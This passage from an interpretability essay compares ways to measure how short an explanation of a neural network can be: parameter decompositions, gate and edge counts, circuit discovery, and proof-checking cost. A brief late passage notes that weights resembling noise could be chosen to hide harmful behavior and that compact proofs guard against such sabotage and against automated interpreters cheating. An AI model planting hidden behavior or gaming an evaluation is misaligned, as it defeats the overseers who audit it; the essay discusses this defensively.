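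Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals that people would actually make when studying or editing the network. This standard is sensible for editing, but it makes the fidelity tolerance depend on how the decomposition is used, so two researchers could get different description lengths for the same network. It is also unclear whether such a decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to combine as intended.

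### What the description should describe

Bushnaq and colleagues also leave open what the shortest description should describe. They want to understand the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output, but VPD minimizes the length of a description of the weights that matter on each input. They call this length "merely a proxy measure".

Rank can undercount mechanisms. The VPD paper cites a theoretical construction with 64 small mechanisms in layers only 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight share neurons so that their sum is still a rank-one matrix, and a count of rank-one pieces therefore treats eight mechanisms as one. VPD partly corrects for this with a penalty that is higher for one subcomponent active half the time than for two that are each active a quarter of the time. The paper doesn't claim that this is the best correction, and it says that no general measure of a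 subcomponent's computational simplicity exists yet.

A list of parts also omits how they work together. The 205 subcomponents active at one position form 20,910 pairs, and the network's nonlinear functions can make a pair's combined effect differ from the sum of its members' separate effects. If each pair interacted in its own way, a description of the interactions could be much longer than the list of parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this problem for SAEs by requiring that a reader can understand each entry separately. Bushnaq and colleagues report early signs that interactions in their model are simpler than the worst case, but they consider the evidence far from definitive.

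They also drew graphs of how strongly subcomponents influence one another, for example when the model closes a bracket. Such a graph shows where information flows, but computing the output from it also requires the original network. The graph's length therefore doesn't include the information needed to describe that network.

### Length per input and length over all inputs

All these methods mainly minimize the length of an explanation for one input, averaged over many inputs, but an explanation of the whole network has to include every component that matters on any input. For VPD, the two lengths are very different. The lengths below are ranges because a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in the larger matrices, and the published counts don't fully separate these two kinds of subcomponent.

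| What the reader receives | Length |
|---|---|
| Names of the 205 subcomponents that matter at one position | about 2,700 bits |
| Those 205 subcomponents themselves | 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers |
| All 9,972 subcomponents in use | 19 to 37 million numbers |
| The original 24 matrices | 28 million numbers |

Describing the subcomponents that matter at one position takes 1% to 3% as many numbers as the weights. Describing the subcomponents for all positions takes between two thirds and four thirds as many numbers as the weights they replace, so the decomposition may be no shorter than the network.

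The incompressibility claim is about the length of a description that covers all inputs. It would be trivially false for single inputs, because a network's behavior on any one input has a short description. Each answer in the four-number network's lookup table is short, and the table is long only because it has so many answers. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases has the same form. A model could use only a few simple mechanisms on each input and still need a huge number in total, because rare inputs use rare mechanisms.

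The length per input matters for whether a person could follow a single decision. If a person can, an auditor could investigate one suspicious output even when nobody could read the full explanation.

VPD's totals don't settle the incompressibility claim for this model, since another decomposition might be shorter. VPD already reduces the second layer to about a third of its original size. That layer's query matrix, which helps determine where the model attends, uses only 15 subcomponents and takes 26 times fewer numbers to describe than the original. Counting bits instead of numbers could also give a different result. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that rarely active subcomponents can be rounded more coarsely, because errors in them affect fewer outputs.

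## Length as the size of a circuit

Bushnaq and colleagues measure their parameter components in bits, but many interpretability researchers look for the circuit that produces a behavior and simply count its parts. Complexity theorists, who have measured circuits for much longer, use the word for a graph of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. The circuit size of a function is the smallest number of gates needed to compute it. Because a gate circuit may compute the function in any way, a gate count suits explanations of a network's answers. A count of parts suits explanations of the network's internal computation, since a circuit in interpretability has to consist of parts of the network.

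### The largest of four numbers in logic gates

The rule "output the largest" takes about 100 gates for four 6-bit numbers. To compare two numbers a and b, start at the lowest bit and keep a running verdict c, which is 1 if a is larger so far. At each higher bit, the verdict stays the same if the two bits agree and otherwise becomes a's bit:

c′ = c ⊕ ((aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ) ∧ (aᵢ ⊕ c)).

Here ⊕ outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and ∧ outputs 1 if both are 1. This step takes four gates for each of the five higher bits and two for the lowest. Copying the larger number to the output takes two more gates per bit. Finding the larger of two six-bit numbers therefore takes 34 gates, and finding the largest of four takes three such circuits, or 102 gates.

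Most functions need far more gates. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) recounts Claude Shannon's 1949 proof that most yes-or-no functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates. The proof uses the same kind of counting argument as the one for short programs, which shows that most of these functions need a description of about 2ⁿ bits. There are 16 kinds of two-input gate, so describing a circuit of s gates takes 4 bits per gate for its kind and about 2 log₂ s bits per gate for where its inputs come from. This gives roughly half of Shannon's figure. The rest comes from the fact that the order in which we list the gates doesn't matter, so a circuit can be described in fewer bits. For 24 input bits, 2ⁿ/n is about 700,000. The four-number network has six output bits, and the same argument shows that most functions with 24 input bits and six output bits need more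 than 3.6 million gates.

The choice of gates changes these counts by at most a constant factor, whereas the choice of machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most an added constant. For example, finding out whether an odd number of n bits are 1 takes n − 1 gates if ⊕ is available. If only AND and OR are available and negation is free, it takes 3(n − 1), because each ⊕ then needs three gates. The choice of gates may therefore affect a claim that an explanation is half as long as the network, but not a claim that it is a thousand times shorter.

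An exact gate circuit for an average four-number network must also reproduce its roughly 13,400 mistakes. About 8,600 gates are enough to recognize every pattern of the first 12 input bits and every pattern of the last 12. Each mistake then needs one more gate to combine a pattern from each half, and about three more to flip the output bits that the network gets wrong. The total is around 63,000 gates.

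The network itself is much larger by this measure. For each input it does about 12,500 multiplications and as many additions. At 32-bit precision, each operation takes roughly 1,000 gates, even with the weights wired in, for a total of about 25 million gates.

| Description | Length in bits | Size in gates |
|---|---|---|
| Rule "output the largest" | 144 | 102 |
| Rule plus exceptions | about 240,000 | about 63,000 |
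| The network | 266,240 | roughly 25 million |
| Lookup table | 100,663,296 | under 20 million |

The best exact description is only a tenth shorter than the network in bits, but it has about 400 times fewer gates. A gate count doesn't include the bits needed to specify the wiring. Writing out all 63,000 of the description's gates takes about 36 bits per gate, or 2.3 million bits in total, which is more than eight times the length of the weights. The network's 25 million gates repeat a few designs for multiplying and adding, so they can be described in far fewer bits than their number suggests.

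The 400-fold saving means little, as the last row shows. A tree of switches can look up any function with these input and output sizes using fewer than 20 million gates, so on this estimate even a circuit for a random table is smaller than the network. If length is measured in gates, the incompressibility claim would be false for every network with this architecture, because high-precision arithmetic takes more gates than looking up a function of 24 bits.

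### Proving that a function needs many gates

For larger networks no such table is feasible, and proving the claim would require a lower bound on the number of gates that one particular function needs. Until recently, the best bounds for explicit functions (those someone can actually write down) were only small multiples of n, the number of input bits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) cites a bound of about 3.1n by Li and Yang and a recent improvement to 3.5n by Mishra and Santhanam. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, nobody could name a function in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) that needs even 10n gates.

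That changed on November 24, 2026, when OpenAI posted an AI-written proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no algorithm can use substantially fewer. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more shocked by the lower bound than by the value, because he had expected proving any exponent above 2 to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

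One step of the proof concerns networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, credits Weis with deriving from it the first superlinear bound for ordinary gates. Some explicit function of N bits needs at least a constant times N(log₂ N)^η gates, for some η above zero. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's networks to gates. For a list of 2ʷ items with 2w bits each, N is 2w × 2ʷ, and every circuit that tests the list has more than

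N(w^η − 3)/4

gates once w is large enough.

The theorem is a major result in complexity theory, but it can't give a useful minimum size for an explanation. The proof gives no value for η. If η were 0.1, the formula would be positive only for w above 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and no physical list has 2^59,049 items.

The older linear bounds are too small as well. At 16.6 bits per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 16,600 bits, so a bound of 3.5n is 58,100 gates. A model with 7 billion parameters does about 14 trillion arithmetic operations on such a prompt. Even if someone proved that bound for the model's own function, it would still allow an explanation more than 100 million times smaller than the model.

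Much stronger results are known for restricted circuits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* reports that OpenAI found an explicit function for which circuits with three layers of gates (OR, AND, OR) need a size that grows faster than 2^(c√n) for every constant c. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which implies that some explicit polynomials need more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. One of them is the permanent of a matrix, which takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products. Mathematicians can exploit the structure of these functions in a proof, but nobody has a comparable bound for a function that a network learned from data.

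### Finding a circuit inside a network

In interpretability, a circuit is what remains after researchers disable the parts of a network that a behavior doesn't need. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually exact definition. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The residual stream is the list of numbers that layers pass to one another. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A circuit in which one neuron is connected to one read point and one write point has three nodes and two edges.

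To find a circuit, they first chose a task on which the model has to decide between two possible next tokens. They used 20 such tasks in Python code, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They then gave every node an on-off switch. A node that is switched off always keeps its average value over the training data. An optimizer adjusted the switches to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The score is the number of edges left when the circuit reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. In natural-log units, that loss means a geometric mean probability of 86% for the right token. Guessing between the two tokens would give a loss of 0.69.

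As a further check, they switch off the circuit and leave the rest of the network running. Performance on the task then drops severely, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

Ordinary networks give large circuits on this test because nearly every weight is nonzero and each neuron connects to every channel. Gao and colleagues therefore trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

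Varying the target loss produced a length-error curve for a sparse model and for a dense model that predicts code equally well. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Reaching a lower loss always took more edges, but with enough edges the circuits could be made arbitrarily accurate.

The 16-fold ratio probably overstates the difference. The switches remove nodes, not individual edges, so a dense circuit keeps every weight between the remaining nodes, including weights too small to matter. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be better, and it might shrink the dense circuits considerably.

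The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

A second circuit, which determines how many brackets should close a list, also led to correct predictions about new inputs. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correct predictions are better evidence of understanding than a small edge count, because someone could find a small circuit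 without being able to predict its behavior.

### Sparsity and scale

When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and the connections can be arranged in more ways.

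An edge count leaves out the information needed to specify which weights are nonzero. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this takes about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to the bits for its value. Quadrupling the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed adds 2 bits for each nonzero weight, or 20 million bits for a model with 10 million of them. The wider model therefore has a longer description, even though its circuits are smaller.

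Gao and colleagues could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to the incompressibility claim.

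To study an existing dense model, they train a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second experiment had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. An explanation of the dense model that relies on bridges would also have to count the bridges in its length.

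### What the count depends on

A circuit's size can vary greatly depending on what counts as part of it. The string-closing circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its neurons and channels to the rest of the network. The published diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges. The diagram also omits 59 other channels and neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues simplified the bracket circuit by hand. In a few places, they merged nodes that seemed redundant and rescaled the result, but they warn that merging can hide cases where one node has several functions.

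Counting a circuit's size in coarser units gives smaller numbers. The 2022 language circuit looks small when measured as more than two dozen attention heads, but larger when measured by the channels inside them. Circuits made of dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders can look large. Gao and colleagues cite some with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

Even a count of individual weights depends on the coordinates in which we write the network. In the four-number network, the attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so we can replace the key matrix with the identity matrix and adjust the query matrix to compensate. The identity matrix has 32 nonzero entries, while the original key matrix has 1,024. The same method works for the value and output matrices. A change of coordinates also reduces 32 of the 64 number embeddings to a single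 nonzero entry each. The network still gives the same answers, apart from rounding, but it now has 5,344 edges instead of 8,320. Edge counts are a fair measure only if the rules fix the coordinates or allow a search for the ones that give the fewest edges.

The size of a circuit also depends on how nodes are disabled. Suppose a channel always has the value 5 and later layers rely on it. Setting it to zero breaks the network, so the channel belongs to the circuit, but setting it to its average changes nothing, so the channel is left out. The 5 then isn't counted in the explanation's length, and neither are the averages of the other disabled nodes. Averages can also be unrealistic. If a channel is always either 1 or −1, its average may be 0, a value that the later layers have never received. Gao and colleagues regard averaging as an imperfect test of faithfulness and think full confidence would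 need a variant of causal scrubbing, which replaces a node's value with its value on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

The size of any circuit that researchers find is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one, and finding the smallest is hard in general. For example, a network might answer whether a town has a fire station nearby. It has one hidden neuron per station, which is active for the towns that the station serves, and it answers yes if any neuron is active. If every town is served, the network always answers yes. When neurons outside a circuit are set to zero, the circuit still gives the right answers exactly when its stations together serve every town. Finding the smallest circuit therefore means finding the smallest set of stations that covers all the towns, which is the set cover problem. Unless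 P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the smallest set, or even guarantee one whose size is within a factor somewhat below the natural logarithm of the number of towns.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) analyzed many versions of circuit discovery for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks without attention. Many versions are intractable, though more modest goals are feasible. Some versions stay intractable even when features of the network or the circuit are small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

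One modest goal is to find a circuit from which no single node can be removed. Researchers can do this by deleting nodes one at a time until any further deletion would cause an error, but the result may be far from the smallest circuit. By analogy, suppose one large station serves all 100 towns and 100 small ones serve one town each. If the procedure deletes the large station first, it has to keep all 100 small ones, although the large one would have been enough.

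These are worst cases, and trained networks may be easier. Even so, the pruning method of Gao and colleagues often left nodes that they could remove by hand.

*Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* cites a proof that a version of the smallest-circuit problem for logic gates is hard if the exponential time hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that satisfiability, a standard hard problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. AI-generated algorithms refuted it in 2026, and Zhou gives another proof that it is false, so the cited proof no longer shows that the problem is hard. The set cover argument doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

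### Nodes that contain everything

If one node can contain the whole network, the incompressibility claim is trivially false, just as it was earlier when a single step could be labeled "compute the output". Counting attention heads comes close to allowing this for the four-number network, which has only one head, so the circuit for anything it does has size 1.

Complexity theory avoids the problem by fixing the permitted gates in advance, each with two inputs and one output. Interpretability researchers can also fix a list of permitted nodes before looking for a circuit, as Gao and colleagues do with single neurons and channels. If larger nodes are useful, the count can include the gates inside them. A node that finds the largest of four numbers then adds 102 gates.

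### Maps that do the work

A similar problem arises when the explanation is an algorithm written separately from the network. Researchers then need an alignment map, which translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. In causal abstraction, the algorithm explains the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network.

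*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map may be any function. In one experiment, flexible maps perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

The four-number network shows how this can happen. Take an algorithm that first finds the larger of the first two numbers, m₁, then the larger of the last two, m₂, and outputs the larger of m₁ and m₂. The network doesn't work this way, since its attention head compares all four numbers at once. But before the attention step, its internal values identify all four inputs, so a map can read off the first two numbers and compute m₁ itself. To set m₁ to 40, the map replaces the internal values with those the network would have if the first two inputs were both 40. The network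 then almost always gives the same output as the algorithm, even though it never computes m₁.

Requiring the map to be linear rules this out. Before the attention step, the values at each position depend only on the number there, so a linear map can produce only sums of the form f(a) + g(b). Such a sum cannot always equal the larger of a and b. Its values for the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), and so do its values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the larger numbers add up to 1 for the first two pairs and 2 for the other two.

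Most interpretability papers use linear maps, but linearity is an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way. It also reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that represents one of an algorithm's variables nonlinearly. Banning nonlinear maps might therefore exclude a few correct explanations.

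Sutter and colleagues argue that without linearity there is no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. One candidate is to measure the map and the algorithm in bits and add their lengths, as one would for anything else left out of an explanation. The total then includes the comparison done by the map that computes m₁. This total depends on the code, but nobody has to decide in advance what form the network's representations take.

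### Circuits for every input

The opposite problem appears when a circuit has to cover everything the network does. For one input, a circuit in the four-number network can leave out the embeddings of the 60 or more numbers that don't occur, which leaves at most 6,400 of the 8,320 weights. A second input can use up to four more embeddings, and 16 inputs are enough to use all 64. Together, the circuits for those 16 inputs make up the whole network.

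An explanation that can only keep or delete parts, and must match the network exactly on every input, can leave out only parts that never affect the output. The incompressibility claim is then trivially true of any network without useless parts. A narrower target, such as one task and a stated loss, makes the claim testable, and on 20 simple tasks the sparse models had small circuits. An explanation of the whole network has to be allowed to describe many parts at once. "Larger numbers get more attention" covers all 64 embeddings in one statement, though its length should include any corrections needed to reach the stated accuracy.

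Explaining each part of a network separately doesn't make the explanation shorter than the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have their own explanations, using the sparse code model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and a dense language model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had explanations in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable, and 99.9% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models are zero. But a 100-character sentence takes 800 bits, while a nonzero 16-bit weight and its location take about 27, so an explanation with one such sentence for every nonzero weight would be about 30 times longer than the network.

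## Length as the cost of checking a proof

An explanation can be short and still take a lot of work to check. "The four-number network attends to the largest number and copies it" is one sentence, but a skeptic may have to run the network on millions of inputs to find out how often the claim holds. Gross and colleagues include this work in the length by turning the explanation into a proof that the network performs well and counting the operations needed to check the proof.

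### What the proof establishes and what it costs

The target is one property, the network's accuracy on all 16,777,216 inputs. Each theorem has the form

accuracy ≥ b.

A proof consists of a program and a written argument. The program computes a number from the network's weights, and the argument shows that this number cannot exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network gives b, and the proof length is the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

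Gross and colleagues don't count the written argument toward the length, because they expect any reasonable argument to be much smaller than the weights. For this tiny network, however, the weights take 33 kilobytes, about a dozen pages of text, while the arguments for the various proofs fill more than twenty pages of appendices. These arguments are still short compared with the millions of operations in a run, and the same ones apply to all 151 networks.

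The time it takes to find a proof doesn't count toward its length either. Jason Gross, who led the work, said in episode 40 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025) that a compact proof is one that is quick to check. It can include a table that took far longer to find than it takes to verify.

An explanation rarely covers everything in a network, and a proof has to account for the rest. Gao and colleagues set the parts outside a circuit to their average values. Gross and colleagues instead assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most, which they call pessimal ablation. The fidelity tolerance is therefore worst-case, even though the theorem is about average accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* presents the method as a general test that turns any explanation of a network's mechanism into a verifier program. Under this test, a better explanation gives a higher bound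 with less computation.

### Checking every input, or none

Proving that accuracy is at least 0% requires no computation. If any bound were good enough, the shortest proof would therefore have length zero for every network, and the incompressibility claim would be trivially false. Proof length is meaningful only together with tightness, the ratio of the proven bound b to the true accuracy.

At the other extreme, the brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average, and Gross and colleagues estimate its length at about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 8 million per input. The direct count given earlier was about 25,000 operations per input, which puts the total nearer 2³⁹.

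Running the network on half of the inputs can prove a lower bound of up to 50% on its accuracy, and other fractions work the same way. Accepting a weaker bound to save computation in this way requires no understanding of the network. An explanation adds something if its proof gives a higher bound with the same number of operations.

| Proof | Average bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
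| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with cheapest treatment of attention | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The direct count can run the network on about 1,300 inputs with 2²⁵ operations, which proves an accuracy of 0.008%. The cubic proof uses the same number of operations and proves an accuracy of 95.3%.

Random sampling would give a better estimate of accuracy than either. If the network got one of 1,300 random inputs wrong, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99.6%. But sampling needs no understanding of the network, so it can't measure how good an explanation is, and it can easily miss rare failures. Gross told Filan that proofs also give an automated interpretability system a target it can't meet by cheating.

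### The cubic proof

The length of the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible input values (here 64), while the length of the brute-force proof grows with the fifth power.

The network scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Part of each score comes from the attention head, and a small part comes directly from the last number in the input, bypassing the head. The head's part can be split further into how much attention each number gets and what a number adds to the scores when it gets attention. Each of these pieces depends on at most two things, such as the last number and the number attended to, so the program can compute five small tables once and look up every piece in them.

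Checking fewer inputs further reduces the computation. Take the input 5, 9, 60, 20. The largest number is 60, and the last number, 20, affects how the head distributes its attention. The other two, 5 and 9, are distractors. Because the head outputs a weighted average, a mixture of distractors can be no worse than the worst simplified input, in which a single distractor fills all the distractor positions. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all the simplified inputs, such as 5, 5, 60, 20 and 9, 9, 60, 20, it is also right on the original.

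A simplified input contains at most three different numbers. The order of the numbers barely affects these networks' accuracy. Removing the effect of position on attention changed the average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so the proof can assume the worst order without weakening its guarantee much. By a rough count, that leaves 180,000 cases instead of 16.8 million, each needing fewer than 200 operations.

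The proof loses about 4.6 percentage points of accuracy. When a simplified case fails, the proof can't count any input that depends on that case as correct, including inputs that the network gets right.

This proof uses surprisingly little understanding of the network. According to Gross, its only insight is that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number, and the proof treats everything else as an error term. It doesn't use the fact that larger numbers get more attention.

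### Cheaper proofs need more understanding

To run in less than cubic time, the program can't go through every combination of largest number, last number and distractor. The sub-cubic proofs also use the facts that attention rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number in the input.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to the largest number typically favors the right answer by at least 7 points over any other. Attending to a distractor can favor a wrong answer by about 43 points. But a distractor one below the largest number gets about 3.4 times less attention, which reduces its worst effect to about 13 points. For a distractor three below, the worst effect is 1.1 points, so three such distractors together can't outweigh a 7-point lead.

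When the distractors are far enough below the largest number, their exact values don't matter, so the proof can treat them all as the worst possible one. This removes a factor of 64 from the number of cases. The distance needed is usually between 1 and 5, and if a distractor is closer than that, the proof counts the model's answer as wrong. Finding the distance with the simplest method took longer than brute force, but the proof only has to store it and check that it works.

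The program also saves work by finding the worst case for different parts of the network separately, but this can make the bound looser than necessary. Suppose one part adds between 0 and 10 points, depending on the largest number, and another subtracts exactly the same amount. The total is always zero, but adding the two separate worst cases gives −10. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this looseness by moving the average of one part into the other before finding the worst cases. Without this step, the average bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

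The table of attention scores, a product of four matrices, offers another way to reduce computation because it is very close to rank one. On average, its strongest rank-one piece is about 620 times as strong as the next, because the scores vary almost entirely with the size of the number attended to. The program can use the strongest pieces exactly and put a limit on the rest, without multiplying out the full matrices. With the limit that takes the least computation, the bound drops to 0.316. For a network of this size, the proof takes about 2²¹ operations, no fewer than the ordinary sub-cubic proof, and it would take fewer only in larger networks.

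Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying. They know that the head copies the number it attends to, but they don't have a compact explanation of how the matrices produce this behavior, so the program multiplies the matrices out in full.

### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by counting the numbers it leaves unexplained. They treat some parts of the network as black boxes, whose contents the program has to look up or compute. This count, called the unexplained dimensionality, is the number of free parameters needed to specify what all the black boxes do. For example, a black box that turns each of 64 inputs into two numbers has 128 unexplained dimensions.

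The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box that gives 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, for a total of 2³⁰ dimensions. The cubic proof replaces the black box with the five tables. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 dimensions, or about 2¹⁴. The proofs that treat attention as nearly rank one leave about 2¹² dimensions.

The cubic proof leaves more numbers unexplained than the network has weights (8,320), and the best proofs leave roughly half as many as the cubic proof. Most of the reduction from 2³⁰ comes from using the architecture, which is the same for every network of this type, trained or not. By this count, understanding what the network learned accounts for only a small part of the reduction.

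Across all the proofs, more understanding goes with worse bounds, because researchers use their understanding to shorten proofs, and shorter proofs give looser bounds. Among proofs of the same kind, though, a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. For one group of sub-cubic proofs, for example, the bound was higher in networks whose attention table was closer to rank one (R² = 0.41).

### Structureless noise

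The rank-one account of attention is very accurate, but among the proofs based on it, the one that takes the least computation to check certifies only about a third of the inputs. The main difficulty is structureless noise, meaning small leftover terms with no known pattern.

Gross and colleagues remove the strongest one or two components from each of the four matrices behind the attention scores, leaving what looks like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, multiplying the four remainders gives attention scores that differ by at most 1.85 within a row. Increasing an input number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless. But a proof that avoids the full multiplication has to bound the noise in some other way.

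| How the noise is limited | Largest difference allowed | In steps from one number to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row-by-row limit after some multiplication | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Strongest piece of each remainder | about 43 | 6 |
| Row-by-row limit with no multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Overall size of each remainder | 2,732 | about 390 |

The limits are so loose because random terms mostly cancel, and a proof can't assume this. Each entry in a product of two of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If their signs are random, the sum is typically √32, or about 5.7, times the size of one term, but in the worst case it is 32 times as large as one term. After three multiplications, the worst case is about 180 times the typical one.

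A limit of 97 means a number might get as much attention as one 14 higher. The largest number is at least 14 above every smaller one in only about 40% of inputs, which helps explain the bound of 0.316.

The noise may have some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover entries with random ones, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value is about four standard deviations above that average. Nobody has identified a pattern that would explain this, so a proof cannot yet use one.

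For this network, multiplying out the matrices takes an acceptable amount of computation. Gross told Filan that the problem becomes much worse when nonlinear functions separate the matrices. The program then has to check all the ways those functions could combine the noise, which amounts to running the network on every input. In a deep network, the limit on the noise also grows from layer to layer.

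### Understanding a network without a short proof

In the earlier example of a file of a million coin tosses, anyone who knows where the file came from can be confident that at least 49% of the tosses are heads. Proving this for the particular file requires checking at least 490,000 heads. The proof is much longer than the explanation, but reading more of the file wouldn't improve the explanation.

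The leftover attention scores are similar. Describing them as random-looking and too small to matter seems to explain them well, and a researcher can test this description by removing them and measuring accuracy. Gross told Filan that he thinks replacing the attention table with its rank-one part slightly improves the network. A researcher could therefore understand this attention head well and still have no short proof that it works. In such cases, proof length makes the network look less compressible than it is.

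Gross and colleagues instead argue that difficulties with proofs are really difficulties with understanding. This argument is convincing for copying, where they lack an account of how the matrices work. But it is less convincing for the noise, because they also suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't build up across layers. If no such reason exists, the missing proof doesn't show that anyone has overlooked something.

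The stricter standard is useful when somebody might have chosen the weights to hide something. Weights that look like noise could produce harmful behavior on a few inputs while hardly changing average accuracy, but a proof that covers every input has to account for that behavior. The work of ruling out bad combinations of noise should therefore count toward the explanation's length if the reader is worried about sabotage, but not if they only want to know how the network usually finds the largest number.

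There are a few ways to shorten such proofs. Gross described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise, although the proof then applies to the fine-tuned network rather than the original. Some apparent noise also comes from mechanisms that are useful on other inputs, so training can't simply remove it. Networks could instead store those mechanisms in a systematic arrangement whose overlaps are easy to limit. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of the typical effects of noise.

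A short, tight proof shows that a network's accuracy has a short explanation. We can conclude much less from a long proof, which may be long because of noise, because nobody has understood the network yet, or because nobody has found a better argument.

### A layer that computes an integral

Unlike most transformers, the four-number network has no layer of neurons between its attention head and its output. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with such a layer. This network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by 59.

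Earlier work had found that the network represents numbers as angles, as on a clock face. Its 512 neurons receive a wave that depends on half the sum, cos(k(a + b)/2), and turn it into one that depends on the whole sum, cos(k(a + b)), where k is one of a few frequencies. Researchers had confirmed this by running the layer on every input, but they did not know how the layer doubled the angle.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase shift φ, and that its effect on the output has almost exactly twice that shift. These shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral:

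∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. ReLU is the function each neuron applies, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the estimate of the area under the curve, much as students approximate an integral by hand.

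This gives a quick way to bound the layer's error. The main part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so the height of a narrow rectangle can't be far from the curve. The program adds up the largest possible error of every rectangle in one pass through the neurons. The result holds for all values of a, b and c, so the program doesn't have to run the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The total work is linear in the number of the layer's weights, and it can't be much less because the program has to read them.

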